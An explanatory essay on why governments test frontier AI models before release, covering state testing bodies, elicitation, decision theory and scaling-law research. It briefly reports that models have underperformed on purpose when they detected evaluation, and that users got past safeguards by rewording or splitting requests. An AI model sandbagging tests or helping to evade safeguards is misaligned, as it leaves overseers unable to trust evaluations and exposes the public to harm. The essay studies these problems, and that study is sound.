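# Uncertainty about future AI capabilities as a government reason for early testing

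## The argument and its terms

In pre-deployment testing, the developer, a government or an outside body examines an artificial intelligence (AI) model before its release to the public. Britain and the United States have both set up state bodies to do this since 2023. The original case for testing AI models early was that nobody, including the developer, could say what the next model would be able to do, and officials did not want to find out only after it had caused damage. Regulators of cars and medicines, by contrast, can usually point to people hurt by earlier products.

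The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of research on which nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations advised, calls the resulting choice the "evidence dilemma". If a government acts on thin evidence, it may entrench rules that don't work or that do harm, but waiting for good evidence leaves people exposed, and that evidence comes in slowly while the models change fast. Testing could ease this dilemma by producing evidence sooner. How much it helps depends on the quality of the tests and on what the government does with the results.

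### From training to release

The argument concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry without being built specifically for any of these tasks.

Bengio and colleagues divide the making of such a model into six stages. Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run the data through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This adjusts the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, until the model does well at a simple task such as predicting the next word. If the model can also find a flaw in a web browser, that ability is a by-product of training that nobody programmed in. In post-training,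 developers refine the model with chosen examples and rewards for good answers, alternating between training and testing until the result meets their specification. Next they build a product around the model by adding a chat window, web access, filters against dangerous requests, and "scaffolding", software that lets the model plan and use tools. They then release the product, and afterwards monitor and update it.

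A government can step in at only a few points in this sequence. Before pre-training, there is only a plan and a budget to examine. Testers could look at the raw pre-trained model, but post-training and tools will change what it can do, so their results would soon be out of date. The most useful time to test is between the end of post-training and release, but a company that delays a finished model risks losing customers to a less careful rival.

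Testing can continue after release, but the value of a late finding depends on how the company released the model. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company can add a filter or shut off access, but nobody can recall weights that have been published for download. Testing "before release" can also come late. Leading companies have internal models more capable than anything they offer the public, and a test timed to the public launch happens after staff have already been using the model for months.

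### The testing bodies

The two best-known state testers of AI have both been renamed. Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to avoid being caught unprepared by advances in AI, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, though it is still abbreviated as UK AISI. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart, founded under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). On 29 September 2026, President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported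 in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. NIST's official page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses its latest name and describes its agreements with developers as voluntary. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

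### What testers measure

A capability is something a model can do when competently prompted and equipped, whether or not its maker intended it. An evaluation is a structured test of one property of a model, such as its skill at finding software flaws. The AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed, described four evaluation techniques. Automated question sets are broad but shallow, and mainly help testers decide what to investigate further. In red-teaming, experts probe a model's abilities and try to break its safeguards. Human uplift studies assess how much a model would help someone carry out a harmful task, compared with existing tools such as internet search. Agent evaluations give the model tools and a longer task, and measure how far it gets with little supervision.

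All four can go wrong by underestimating the model. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability in a test, through prompting, tools or further training. A model that fails when a tester simply asks may succeed when the tester lets it run code, picks the best of many attempts, or has several copies criticise one another's work. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites earlier research that found the gain from such techniques comparable to using five to twenty times more computing power in training. A careless test may therefore make a model look much weaker than it would be in the hands of a determined attacker.

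### The argument in five steps

Officials have put the case for early testing in several ways. Stripped down, it runs like this:

1. Nobody can state the next frontier model's capabilities in advance.
2. Some of those capabilities could cause severe harm that is hard to undo.
3. Testing before release reveals such capabilities at modest cost.
4. The skill to test well takes years to build.
5. So a government should start testing before anyone has shown a danger.

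Premise 1 can be true even if forecasts of general progress are good. An official may be sure that the next model will program better than the last and still have no idea whether it can break into a hospital's network. Bengio and colleagues use the term "emergent capabilities" for abilities that arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full information about the training setup. To the extent that such abilities exist, more disclosure by companies would remove only part of the uncertainty.

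Premise 2 is only a claim about what is possible. The usual examples of harm are cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. The argument depends largely on these harms being "hard to undo", because if they were small or reversible, a government could let companies release their models, watch what happened and correct any problems afterwards.

Premise 3 is the weakest. Its claim about cost holds up fairly well, at least for public spending, since developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars and CAISSI's budget for a whole year is a few per cent of that. Delay also burdens the company and its customers. The claim that testing "reveals" capabilities is weaker, because tests before release are much better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than at showing that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a secured network during a test can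 certainly do so, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may have been poorly elicited by the testers. It may also have underperformed. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, and that in experiments some have performed below their ability when under evaluation. The British government acknowledged part of this problem from the start. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that evaluations might not fully establish the limits of a model's capabilities.

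Without premise 4, a government could wait for the first clear danger and hire its testers then. The British record supports the premise only in part. Three months after the institute was founded, its chair, Hogarth (2024), reported that it had 23 technical researchers and had already begun pre-deployment testing, so a state with money and political backing can evidently start that quickly. Testing well seems to take longer. The AI Security Institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and finds that methods transfer poorly from one model or task to another, as one would expect of a skill that people have to learn through practice.

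The conclusion also depends on an unlisted premise, that the state should do the testing even though developers know their own models best. Britain argued in 2023 that outsiders could not verify the companies' results and that some tests require secret knowledge that only governments hold. Someone could accept all four listed premises, reject Britain's argument, and conclude that companies should test early and governments should leave the testing to them.

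### Three things that may be uncertain

Talk of "uncertainty about AI" conflates three questions: what a model can do, what harm would follow, and whether the safeguards hold. Each needs a different kind of test, and answering one can leave the others unanswered.

Testers who want to find out what a model can do want its safeguards off, because a refusal doesn't reveal whether the model could have done the task. The agreements that CAISI signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 allow developers to hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

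The harm a model causes depends on its users as well as on the model. A model may explain every step of an attack to someone who could have found the steps in a library, or to someone who will fail in the laboratory anyway. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it, and it is hard to estimate. Before the Bletchley summit of November 2023, British officials and the security firm Trail of Bits broke a cyberattack into separate tasks and scored language models against experts on each. They concluded that the models might help a novice with a limited number of the tasks. But they had no comparison group of people working without a model, so they could not tell how much difference a model made. In other work from that period, the AI Safety Institute found that models and web search mostly gave users the same information. Models sometimes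 helped users work through a problem in a way that search could not, but they were also wrong often enough that they might set a novice back. The methods are still unsettled three years later, and NIST is taking public comments until February 2027 on draft practices for evaluating uplift.

Working with the company Faculty AI, the AI Safety Institute found that users could immediately get past the safeguards of 2023 models with basic prompting, while more sophisticated attacks took a couple of hours. Bengio and colleagues report that such attacks have since become harder, though users still sometimes succeed by rewording a request or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. How much this matters depends on how the model is released. A very capable model behind strong safeguards on a company's servers may pose less danger than a weaker one whose weights anyone can download, because safeguards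 on a downloaded model are easier to remove. The danger from a downloadable model therefore depends mostly on what it can do.

### Three ways to respond

Gathering information is the mildest response. A government tests models, or has companies report their own test results, and leaves release decisions to the companies. UK AISI works this way. It is not a regulator, it does not certify any system as "safe", and it takes no responsibility for what companies release.

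A government or a company can also bind itself in advance with an if-then commitment, a rule that "if a model can do X, then Y must be in place". X is the capability threshold, a level of ability fixed beforehand. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and such documents typically take this form. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the US executive order of June 2026 has a similar, voluntary structure. The order asks developers of models that pass a classified threshold for cyber capabilities to give the government access for up to 30 days before the first release to selected partners. With if-then commitments, people who disagree about how dangerous future models will be can still agree on what to do if one of them turns out to have a given ability. But an if-then rule depends more on the tests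 than simple information-gathering does, because if testers miss a capability, the extra safeguards are never triggered, whereas an information-gathering body would only lack one finding.

Restricting release is the strongest of the three. It includes delaying release, limiting access to selected users, withholding the weights, and banning the model outright. Restrictions can work even when tests are poor, and a cautious official might see poor tests as a reason to impose them. But they are certain to keep the model from people who would have used it, even if it is harmless.

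A reason to test a model need not be a reason to restrict it, as a case from 2025 shows. Several developers tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons. That possibility was an excellent reason to test, because testing is a small burden compared with the harm of a biological attack. It was a much weaker reason to withhold the models from the public, because withholding them would have meant a large loss whether or not the danger was real, and the companies had the less burdensome option of releasing them with additional safeguards, which they did. They may have judged wrongly, and if the safeguards were easy to break, the same uncertainty would be a much stronger reason against release. But deciding whether they were right requires information that uncertainty about the models' capabilities does not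 provide, namely how well the safeguards hold, how much the models add to what a novice could already do, and how much would be lost by a delay.

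## Before AI: theories of acting on a technology whose effects are unknown

Governments have had to decide what to do about asbestos, nuclear power, genetically modified crops and carbon dioxide while scientists still disagreed about the harm. Many arguments about testing AI early are adapted from those cases, and economists had put some of the original arguments into equations by the mid-1970s. The older work generally supports early testing, but on narrower grounds than simply not knowing what the next model will be able to do.

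### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. Under risk, people don't know what will happen but do know the odds. A champagne maker can't say which bottles will burst in the cellar, but a nearly constant share of them do, so the maker can treat breakage as an ordinary cost. Under uncertainty, nobody can calculate the odds, because the situation is too unusual for anyone to count similar cases. Knight had business decisions in mind, such as whether to enlarge a factory.

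The odds that a new frontier model will have a new ability are hard to estimate from past cases. There are few earlier models to count, and each differs from the last in size, training and tools, any of which might give it a new ability.

Many decision theorists reject Knight's distinction. In the mid-twentieth century, Leonard Savage and others argued that anyone who chooses consistently acts as if they had assigned probabilities to the outcomes. A minister who allows a model to be released without safeguards acts as if danger were unlikely, and refusing to state a probability only makes that judgement harder to check. Daniel Ellsberg replied in 1961 that people do treat known and unknown odds differently. Most would rather bet on an urn with fifty red and fifty black balls than on one with an unknown mix, although they have no reason to think either colour more likely in either urn. Economists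 call this ambiguity aversion, and Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, list it among three effects that may support precaution. It is less clear whether a government should share this aversion, since the harm a model does to someone is no worse when the odds were unknown.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British researcher David Collingridge described the basic problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government could change it easily but doesn't yet know what is wrong with it. By the time the harm is obvious, factories, jobs and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission in the early years of motoring, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Understandably, its members did not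 foresee smog and suburbs. The "evidence dilemma" of current AI policy is much the same problem, but it develops over months rather than decades.

Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting. He advised governments to favour technologies that they could still correct after they had spread, and whose faults would show up quickly and do little damage. For AI, this is a reason to prefer a model that runs on its developer's servers over one whose weights anyone can download, regardless of what either model can do. Pre-deployment testing addresses the other half of the dilemma, the lack of early knowledge, by providing some of that knowledge while changes are still easy to make.

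Governments sometimes delay for reasons other than ignorance, and early knowledge is of little use to a government that can't or won't act on it. Public-health researchers warned about lead in petrol in the 1920s, when it was new, but the United States began to phase it out only in the 1970s.

### The precautionary principle

At the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This rule, Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, is more modest than its reputation suggests, because the threat itself must still justify acting. It also covers only cost-effective measures, and nobody can judge cost-effectiveness without at least a rough idea of the probabilities.

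France's Barnier law of 1995 is narrower still. It applies to damage that is both large and irreversible, and to measures "at an acceptable cost", as Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) translate it in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*. They call the precautionary principle "devoid of practical content", though they think its message to politicians is clear enough.

The European Commission tried to make the precautionary principle more specific in a communication of February 2000, after the BSE crisis and a trade dispute with the United States over hormone-treated beef. Under its guidelines, officials first identify a possible harm and have scientists evaluate it as completely as the data allow. If serious doubt remains, officials may take precautionary measures, but these should be proportionate, treat comparable cases alike, and be based on a comparison of the costs and benefits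 of acting and of not acting. Officials should also review the measures as the science improves and decide who has to produce the missing evidence. For drugs, pesticides and food additives, European law already required manufacturers to show that a product was safe before selling it. The Commission left whether to require this for other products to be decided case by case.

A compulsory test fits these guidelines well because it costs far less than a ban and produces the kind of evidence whose absence prompted precaution. The European Union later included the precautionary principle in its code of practice for general-purpose AI.

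The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the Rio version as close to a truism. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he attacks a stronger version, under which a government should block an activity until somebody shows that it is safe. He argues that this rule, applied consistently, would forbid everything, including the precautions. A regulator that keeps a new drug off the market to spare patients its side effects may leave other patients to die of the disease. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Sunstein thinks the rule seems to give clear guidance only because people focus on one danger, often the more vivid one, and overlook the others. Similarly, a government that holds back an AI model that is very good at finding software flaws keeps it from criminals, but also from the people who would have repaired the flaws.

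This objection is much stronger against bans than against tests. A few weeks' delay for testing also carries some risk, but rarely one as large as the harm the testers are looking for. Gollier and Treich worry that interest groups may exploit gaps in the evidence and that precaution can serve as a cover for protectionism. A testing rule that only the largest companies could afford to satisfy would be open to that suspicion.

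Sunstein keeps a narrower principle for catastrophes. When the worst outcomes are catastrophic and nobody can assign them a probability, he thinks governments may reasonably choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule decision theorists call maximin. His main condition is that the precaution must not be so burdensome that it creates a disaster of its own. The rule is most attractive when avoiding the worst case takes little money or effort, as may be true of testing. It is less helpful for larger decisions, because people can imagine a catastrophe whichever option they consider. Some fear what an advanced model would do, and others fear what a rival country would do if it got the model first. To discard the far-fetched scenarios, officials have to make a rough judgement of probability after all.

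### Irreversible choices and the prospect of learning

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and work by the French economist Claude Henry in the same year gave a reason for caution that applies even to a government that is not averse to risk. Suppose the government can dam a valley now or decide next year. Building now brings a benefit of 10 this year. After that, the dam is equally likely to bring a further 60 or, if the valley turns out to be worth more in its natural state, to do net harm of 40. Building now is therefore worth 10 + 30 − 20 = 20 on average. If the government would learn nothing by waiting a year, waiting is worth only 10, so it should build now.

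Now suppose that research during the year will settle which case is true. A government that waits can build if the news is good and leave the valley alone if it is bad, so waiting is worth half of 60, or 30. Waiting is now the better choice, although nothing about the dam has changed. An official who forgets about the research would value waiting at 10 and building at 20, and would build. The difference between 30 and 10 is the "quasi-option value" of leaving the valley alone, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

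The effect favors waiting, but other considerations can outweigh it. If the first year of the dam brought 25 instead of 10, building at once would be worth 35, while waiting would still be worth 30. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, corrected a critic on this point, explaining that the overall value of waiting can be negative even though the quasi-option value never is.

Fisher and Hanemann also discuss where the learning comes from, which matters for AI. Research can go on while the valley stays undeveloped, but an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the coast of California. If people can learn about a development only by undertaking some of it, the prospect of learning becomes an argument for starting. They thought that research without development was more common, at least for environmental harm, but that the question had to be settled empirically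 in each case.

Many harms build up with use instead of following from a single decision. For these, the prospect of learning more can be a reason to use either more or less now. Gollier and colleagues compare two economies that are identical except that in one, scientists will find out more about a possibly toxic product before people decide how much of it to use later. People in that economy can adjust their later use to the findings, so they can expect to be better off and have less need for sacrifices today. But their future exposure is also more variable, because they will use a lot after good news and little after bad, and people who dislike an uncertain future prepare for it by using less now.

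Which effect is stronger depends on the shape of the utility function v, which describes how much people value each level of consumption. Economists measure risk aversion by −v″/v′ and "prudence", the tendency to save against an uncertain future, by −v‴/v″. Gollier and colleagues prove that better information leads to less early use only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. For the most common family of utility functions, this requires a coefficient of relative risk aversion below 1. Published estimates of that coefficient run from 0.1 to 100, and explaining the returns on shares would take a value of around 30. So it is quite possible that expecting better science is a reason for less precaution today.

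Irreversibility favours caution. In one simulation, with a coefficient of 0.5, early use fell from 10 with no information to 4 in the most informative case, and to less than 2 when people could not reverse the pollution. With a coefficient of 2, the two effects worked in opposite directions and the result was ambiguous. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, though not everywhere.

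Precautions can be irreversible too. Gollier and colleagues cite Charles Kolstad's work on pollution control, in which a society that buys the equipment can't get its money back if it later learns the pollution was harmless. A licensing agency is also hard to close once it has staff and a budget. Publishing an AI model's weights is more like building the dam, because the developer can't recall them. The irreversibility argument is weaker for a model kept on a company's own servers, unless the harm itself is permanent.

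### What a test is worth

Hanemann (1989) showed in *Information and the concept of option value* that in an all-or-nothing decision, the option value of waiting can't exceed the value of the information. The value of information is how much better a decision turns out, on average, because someone learned something before making it. Analysts can calculate it for a test of an AI model if they assume some numbers.

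Suppose a new model has a dangerous capability with probability 0.05. If it does, and the developer releases it without safeguards, the loss is 1,000 in arbitrary units. Safeguards cost 80 and prevent the loss. Without a test, releasing the model without safeguards has an expected loss of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, which is less than 80, so it is the better choice.

Suppose the developer can first run a test that catches 80% of dangerous models (a sensitivity of 0.8) and clears 90% of harmless ones (a specificity of 0.9). The probability that it flags the model is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.135. A flagged model is still probably harmless, but its chance of being dangerous rises from 5% to about 30%. Releasing it without safeguards would then have an expected loss of nearly 300, so safeguards are well worth adding. If the test clears the model, the chance of danger drops to about 1.2% and the developer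 can release it as it is.

The expected loss is now 0.135 × 80 = 10.8 for safeguards, plus 0.05 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 10 for dangerous models that the test misses. That makes 20.8 instead of 50, so the test is worth 29.2. As Fisher and Hanemann point out, information that costs more than its expected value isn't worth buying, and 29.2 is therefore the most that anyone should pay for this test, counting the cost of delay. Other assumptions give very different values:

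| What changes | Expected loss without the test | Expected loss with it | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the case above) | 50 | 20.8 | 29.2 |
| Sensitivity is 0.3 | 50 | 43.8 | 6.2 |
| Safeguards remove only half the loss | 50 | 40.8 | 9.2 |
| Nobody can act on the result | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Probability of danger is 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of danger is 0.08 | 80 | 28.5 | 51.5 |
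| Probability of danger is 0.5 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Safeguards cost 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Poor elicitation could easily reduce the test's sensitivity to 0.3, and the test would then lose nearly four-fifths of its value. The test is worthless if the developer has already published the weights or if the testers cannot get anyone to act on the results.

When the probability of danger is 0.001, even a flagged model has less than a 1% chance of being dangerous, so the developer should release it whatever the test shows. The test is most valuable at a probability of 0.08, where unguarded release and safeguards both have an expected cost of 80 and a little evidence is enough to change the decision. At a probability of 0.5, an official is about as unsure as possible whether the model is dangerous, but the test is worth nothing. Even a model that passed would still have an 18% chance of being dangerous,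 so the developer should use the safeguards and skip the test. If safeguards cost less, skipping the test and using them becomes the right choice at lower probabilities.

Uncertainty justifies a test only if the result could change what somebody does, and if the test is good enough and takes few enough resources to make that change worthwhile.

The example also partly answers Knight. An official who can't name a probability may still be confident that it lies within a range, and the original test has some value at any probability between about 1% and 28%. Judging whether the probability falls in that range is much easier than picking a single figure, although outside the range the test is a waste of money.

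A weak test can even do harm if officials follow it mechanically. Suppose the probability of danger is 0.12, which makes safeguards the right choice without a test. If officials use the test with a sensitivity of 0.3 and drop the safeguards whenever a model passes, the expected loss rises to about 94, compared with 80 if they ignore the test and keep the safeguards.

The calculation leaves out the benefit of practice. Testers who examine a harmless model this year may do a better job on a dangerous one next year. Such practice could justify some tests whose results are certain to change nothing, but officials who rely on this argument should be able to show that testers' skill is growing.

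### Economic models of AI regulation

Since 2023 economists have built similar reasoning into models of AI regulation. Their recommendations conflict, mostly because they make different assumptions about how society finds out about harm.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI when it may turn out to be disastrous. In their model, each sector uses either an old, safe technology or a new one whose quality grows faster. If a disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capability by then, and some sectors can't switch back. Society learns only by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes it a little less likely that one will happen.

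Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that adoption should start slowly, in the sectors where the possible damage is smallest, and speed up later. In their example, they assume a 20% chance of an eventual disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average, damage of one to five times a sector's output, and a 50% chance that a sector can't switch back. By their formula, 20 years without a disaster would lower the 20% only to about 8%, so full adoption should take a long time. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, it should take about 40 years. If the new technology grows at 3.8%, it should take almost 60.

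Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that the better technology should spread more slowly, because its capacity for damage also grows faster and so much of its benefit lies in the future that a short delay sacrifices relatively little. When the damage is smaller than the technology's output, however, faster growth favours faster adoption. They urge caution about their conclusions and concede that rules which prevented misuse could make faster adoption optimal.

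Acemoglu and Lensman's model does not include testers, so it has few direct implications for pre-deployment testing. But it does support government involvement. In the model, private firms bear only part of the damage a technology causes, so they adopt it too quickly. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first, because the sectors where it would harm society most may not be those where it would harm firms most. One remedy Acemoglu and Lensman consider is keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a long enough record elsewhere.

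Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that only use of the technology reveals its harms, and that wider use reveals them sooner. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 30% chance that it is harmful and does damage of 40 per period. For a single period it isn't worth adopting, since 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −2. But if a period of full use shows whether AI is harmful, and society can then stop, there is a 70% chance of gaining another 10 in the second period. That adds 7, so adoption is worth 5 overall, and even a fairly pessimistic government should adopt AI to find out whether it is harmful.

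Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which evidence arrives whether or not anyone uses the technology, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume. The table shows how each kind of learning affects early adoption. A government counts as optimistic if it would adopt AI even without learning anything more, and pessimistic otherwise.

| How society learns | If adoption is reversible | If it is irreversible |
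|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower for an optimistic government; faster for a pessimistic one, unless it is very pessimistic |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimistic government, no change for a pessimistic one |

This is the contrast between drilling for oil and studying the valley, and here too the answer probably depends on the harm. Gans is persuasive about misinformation, schooling and jobs, where the harm depends on how millions of people change their behaviour, which no laboratory can reproduce. His argument is much weaker for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Testers can find out whether a model can break into a network without letting criminals try it, whereas the first sign of harm through use might be a successful attack. The official case for early testing has mostly been about attacks of this kind, so his criticism largely doesn't apply to it,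 although a laboratory test still can't show how many people would misuse the model. Gans isn't against trials either, and in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, an article for Project Syndicate, he prefers small-scale experiments to a pause in development.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) model a developer that can release a system to a small group of users and measure the harm to society before deciding whether to sell it to everyone. The developer collects the whole benefit through the price but bears only one person's share of the harm, so it tests too rarely and releases too much. Making developers pay for all the harm they cause would solve the problem, but if the law caps their liability at their revenue, they again take too much risk. Requiring official approval isn't enough either, because developers still design systems that are more novel,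 and therefore more uncertain, than society would want. Combining compulsory testing with limited liability comes closest to the ideal, provided that the test is short compared with the life of the product. This result relies on the strong assumption that a trial on a tiny group of users reveals the harm completely.

In a new version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) drop that assumption and instead recommend a compulsory limited trial, after which the regulator either approves full release or orders the system's withdrawal. Systems with little uncertainty about their harm can be released to the public without a trial. In this version, larger trials are more likely to yield information, and some doubt always remains. Developers are also more optimistic than the rest of society, and the regulator can't observe their beliefs. Liability therefore fails even for a company that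 could pay any damages, because an optimistic developer doesn't expect to owe them. A tax on expected harm also fails, because the regulator would have to know developers' beliefs to set it correctly, and developers could lower their tax by pretending to be more worried than they are.

Official approval thus went from insufficient to optimal in little more than two years, which is a good reason not to quote either result without its assumptions. In the 2026 version, developers no longer choose how novel a system to build, and that choice was why approval fell short before. Guerreiro and colleagues also measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs and assume that developers can err only by being too optimistic. These assumptions rule out an overcautious regulator, so the model gives no reason to reject the view that regulators exaggerate the danger.

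For simplicity, Guerreiro and colleagues leave out red-teaming, so in their model all information about harm comes from users. If nobody can reverse a release, trials therefore have no purpose, and the regulator should allow or forbid each system according to its expected harm. In practice, developers of downloadable AI models can give a model to expert testers, or offer it for a while on their own servers, before they publish the weights.

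## 2020 to 2023: research finds that new abilities are hard to predict

A test is most useful when the chance that a model is dangerous is neither tiny nor high, so officials deciding what to test need at least a rough estimate of that chance. The obvious way to estimate it is to train small, cheap models and extrapolate from their results to a large one. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers found that this method predicts a model's average performance very well but predicts many specific skills badly. Newer methods predict specific skills better, though mostly those that somebody has already thought of testing.

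### Scaling laws

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model assigns a probability to every possible token, and researchers measure its error by the "loss", the average of −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A model that always assigned the right token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect model would have a loss of zero.

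For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss falls along a simple curve, a power law. For a model with N parameters and plenty of data, the loss is about (N₀/N)^0.076, where N₀ is a constant, so doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by about 5%. For computing power the exponent is 0.050, so ten times as much computing power cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much. These gains are small but very regular, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude, so a company could estimate the loss of a very large model before paying to train it.

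Alongside their curve, Kaplan and colleagues advised a developer with ten times as much computing power to make the model about five times larger and use only twice as much data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded instead that size and data should grow equally, in this case by a factor of about 3.2 each. To test this, they built Chinchilla, which used as much computing power as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion, and four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, so anyone who had judged it by computing power alone would have underestimated it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local empirical models because different experimental setups can give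 different slopes.

Kaplan and colleagues also warned that a smoothly falling loss might hide large changes in what a model can do, just as steady economic growth does not reveal which inventions are behind it.

### Skills that appear suddenly

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes cases in which an ability improved sharply as models grew. Its main examples are other developers' models. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. A version with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25%, versions of Gopher below 6 billion parameters stayed under 30%, while the full model reached 60%. A Google model's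 success rate at writing programs rose from 6% to 13% when its size roughly doubled, after hardly changing over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

Ganguli and colleagues compared forecasting a model's abilities to forecasting the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day. Three-digit addition is a tiny part of what a model learns to predict, so the model can get much better at it without visibly changing its average performance.

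They also described a kind of surprise that depends little on a model's size. People can ask a model anything, so an ability may go unnoticed until somebody types the right request. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found they could get it to discuss any topic, which gave them access to the full range of GPT-3's abilities through the game.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, supplied the definition that later papers argued about. They call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. In practice, this usually meant that scores were no better than guessing up to a certain size and clearly better beyond it. They listed dozens of examples, including these:

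| Ability | Model | Parameters | Operations used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Solving mathematical word problems by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Passing well beyond guesswork on MMLU | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering questions truthfully (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
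| Understanding a word's meaning in context (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

GPT-3 did no better than chance on the Word in Context test, and its developers suspected that the model's basic design or training objective was to blame. Two years later, Google's PaLM succeeded with the same kind of design and about eight times the computing power, which showed that GPT-3's developers had misjudged what larger models would be able to do.

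All of these models have long been obsolete, and their successors can easily add three-digit numbers. Researchers still disagree about how many of the jumps in ability were real.

### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many jumps in performance came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose the correct answer is ten tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Under exact match, a rule that gives credit only when the whole answer is right, the model's expected score is p¹⁰. The table shows the expected score for a few values of p, with a fifty-token answer for comparison.

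| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens in ten | Exact-match score, ten tokens | Exact-match score, fifty tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 | 0.00001 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

The first two columns show no sudden change, but in the last one a model goes from apparently having no ability to getting most answers right. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that real errors aren't independent, but the curves they get by assuming independence look much like the published ones.

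"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) tested whether sudden jumps in ability came from the way answers were scored. On GPT-3's arithmetic, counting how many corrections each answer needed turned the jumps into steady improvement. When answers still had to match exactly but the models were asked many more questions, even the small models, which had seemed unable to do the sums, scored above chance. The paper also examined the emergent abilities that Jason Wei had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of them appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice rule that gives no credit for a near miss. Giving credit only for an unbroken run of correct answers even created "emergent" abilities in image-recognition systems.

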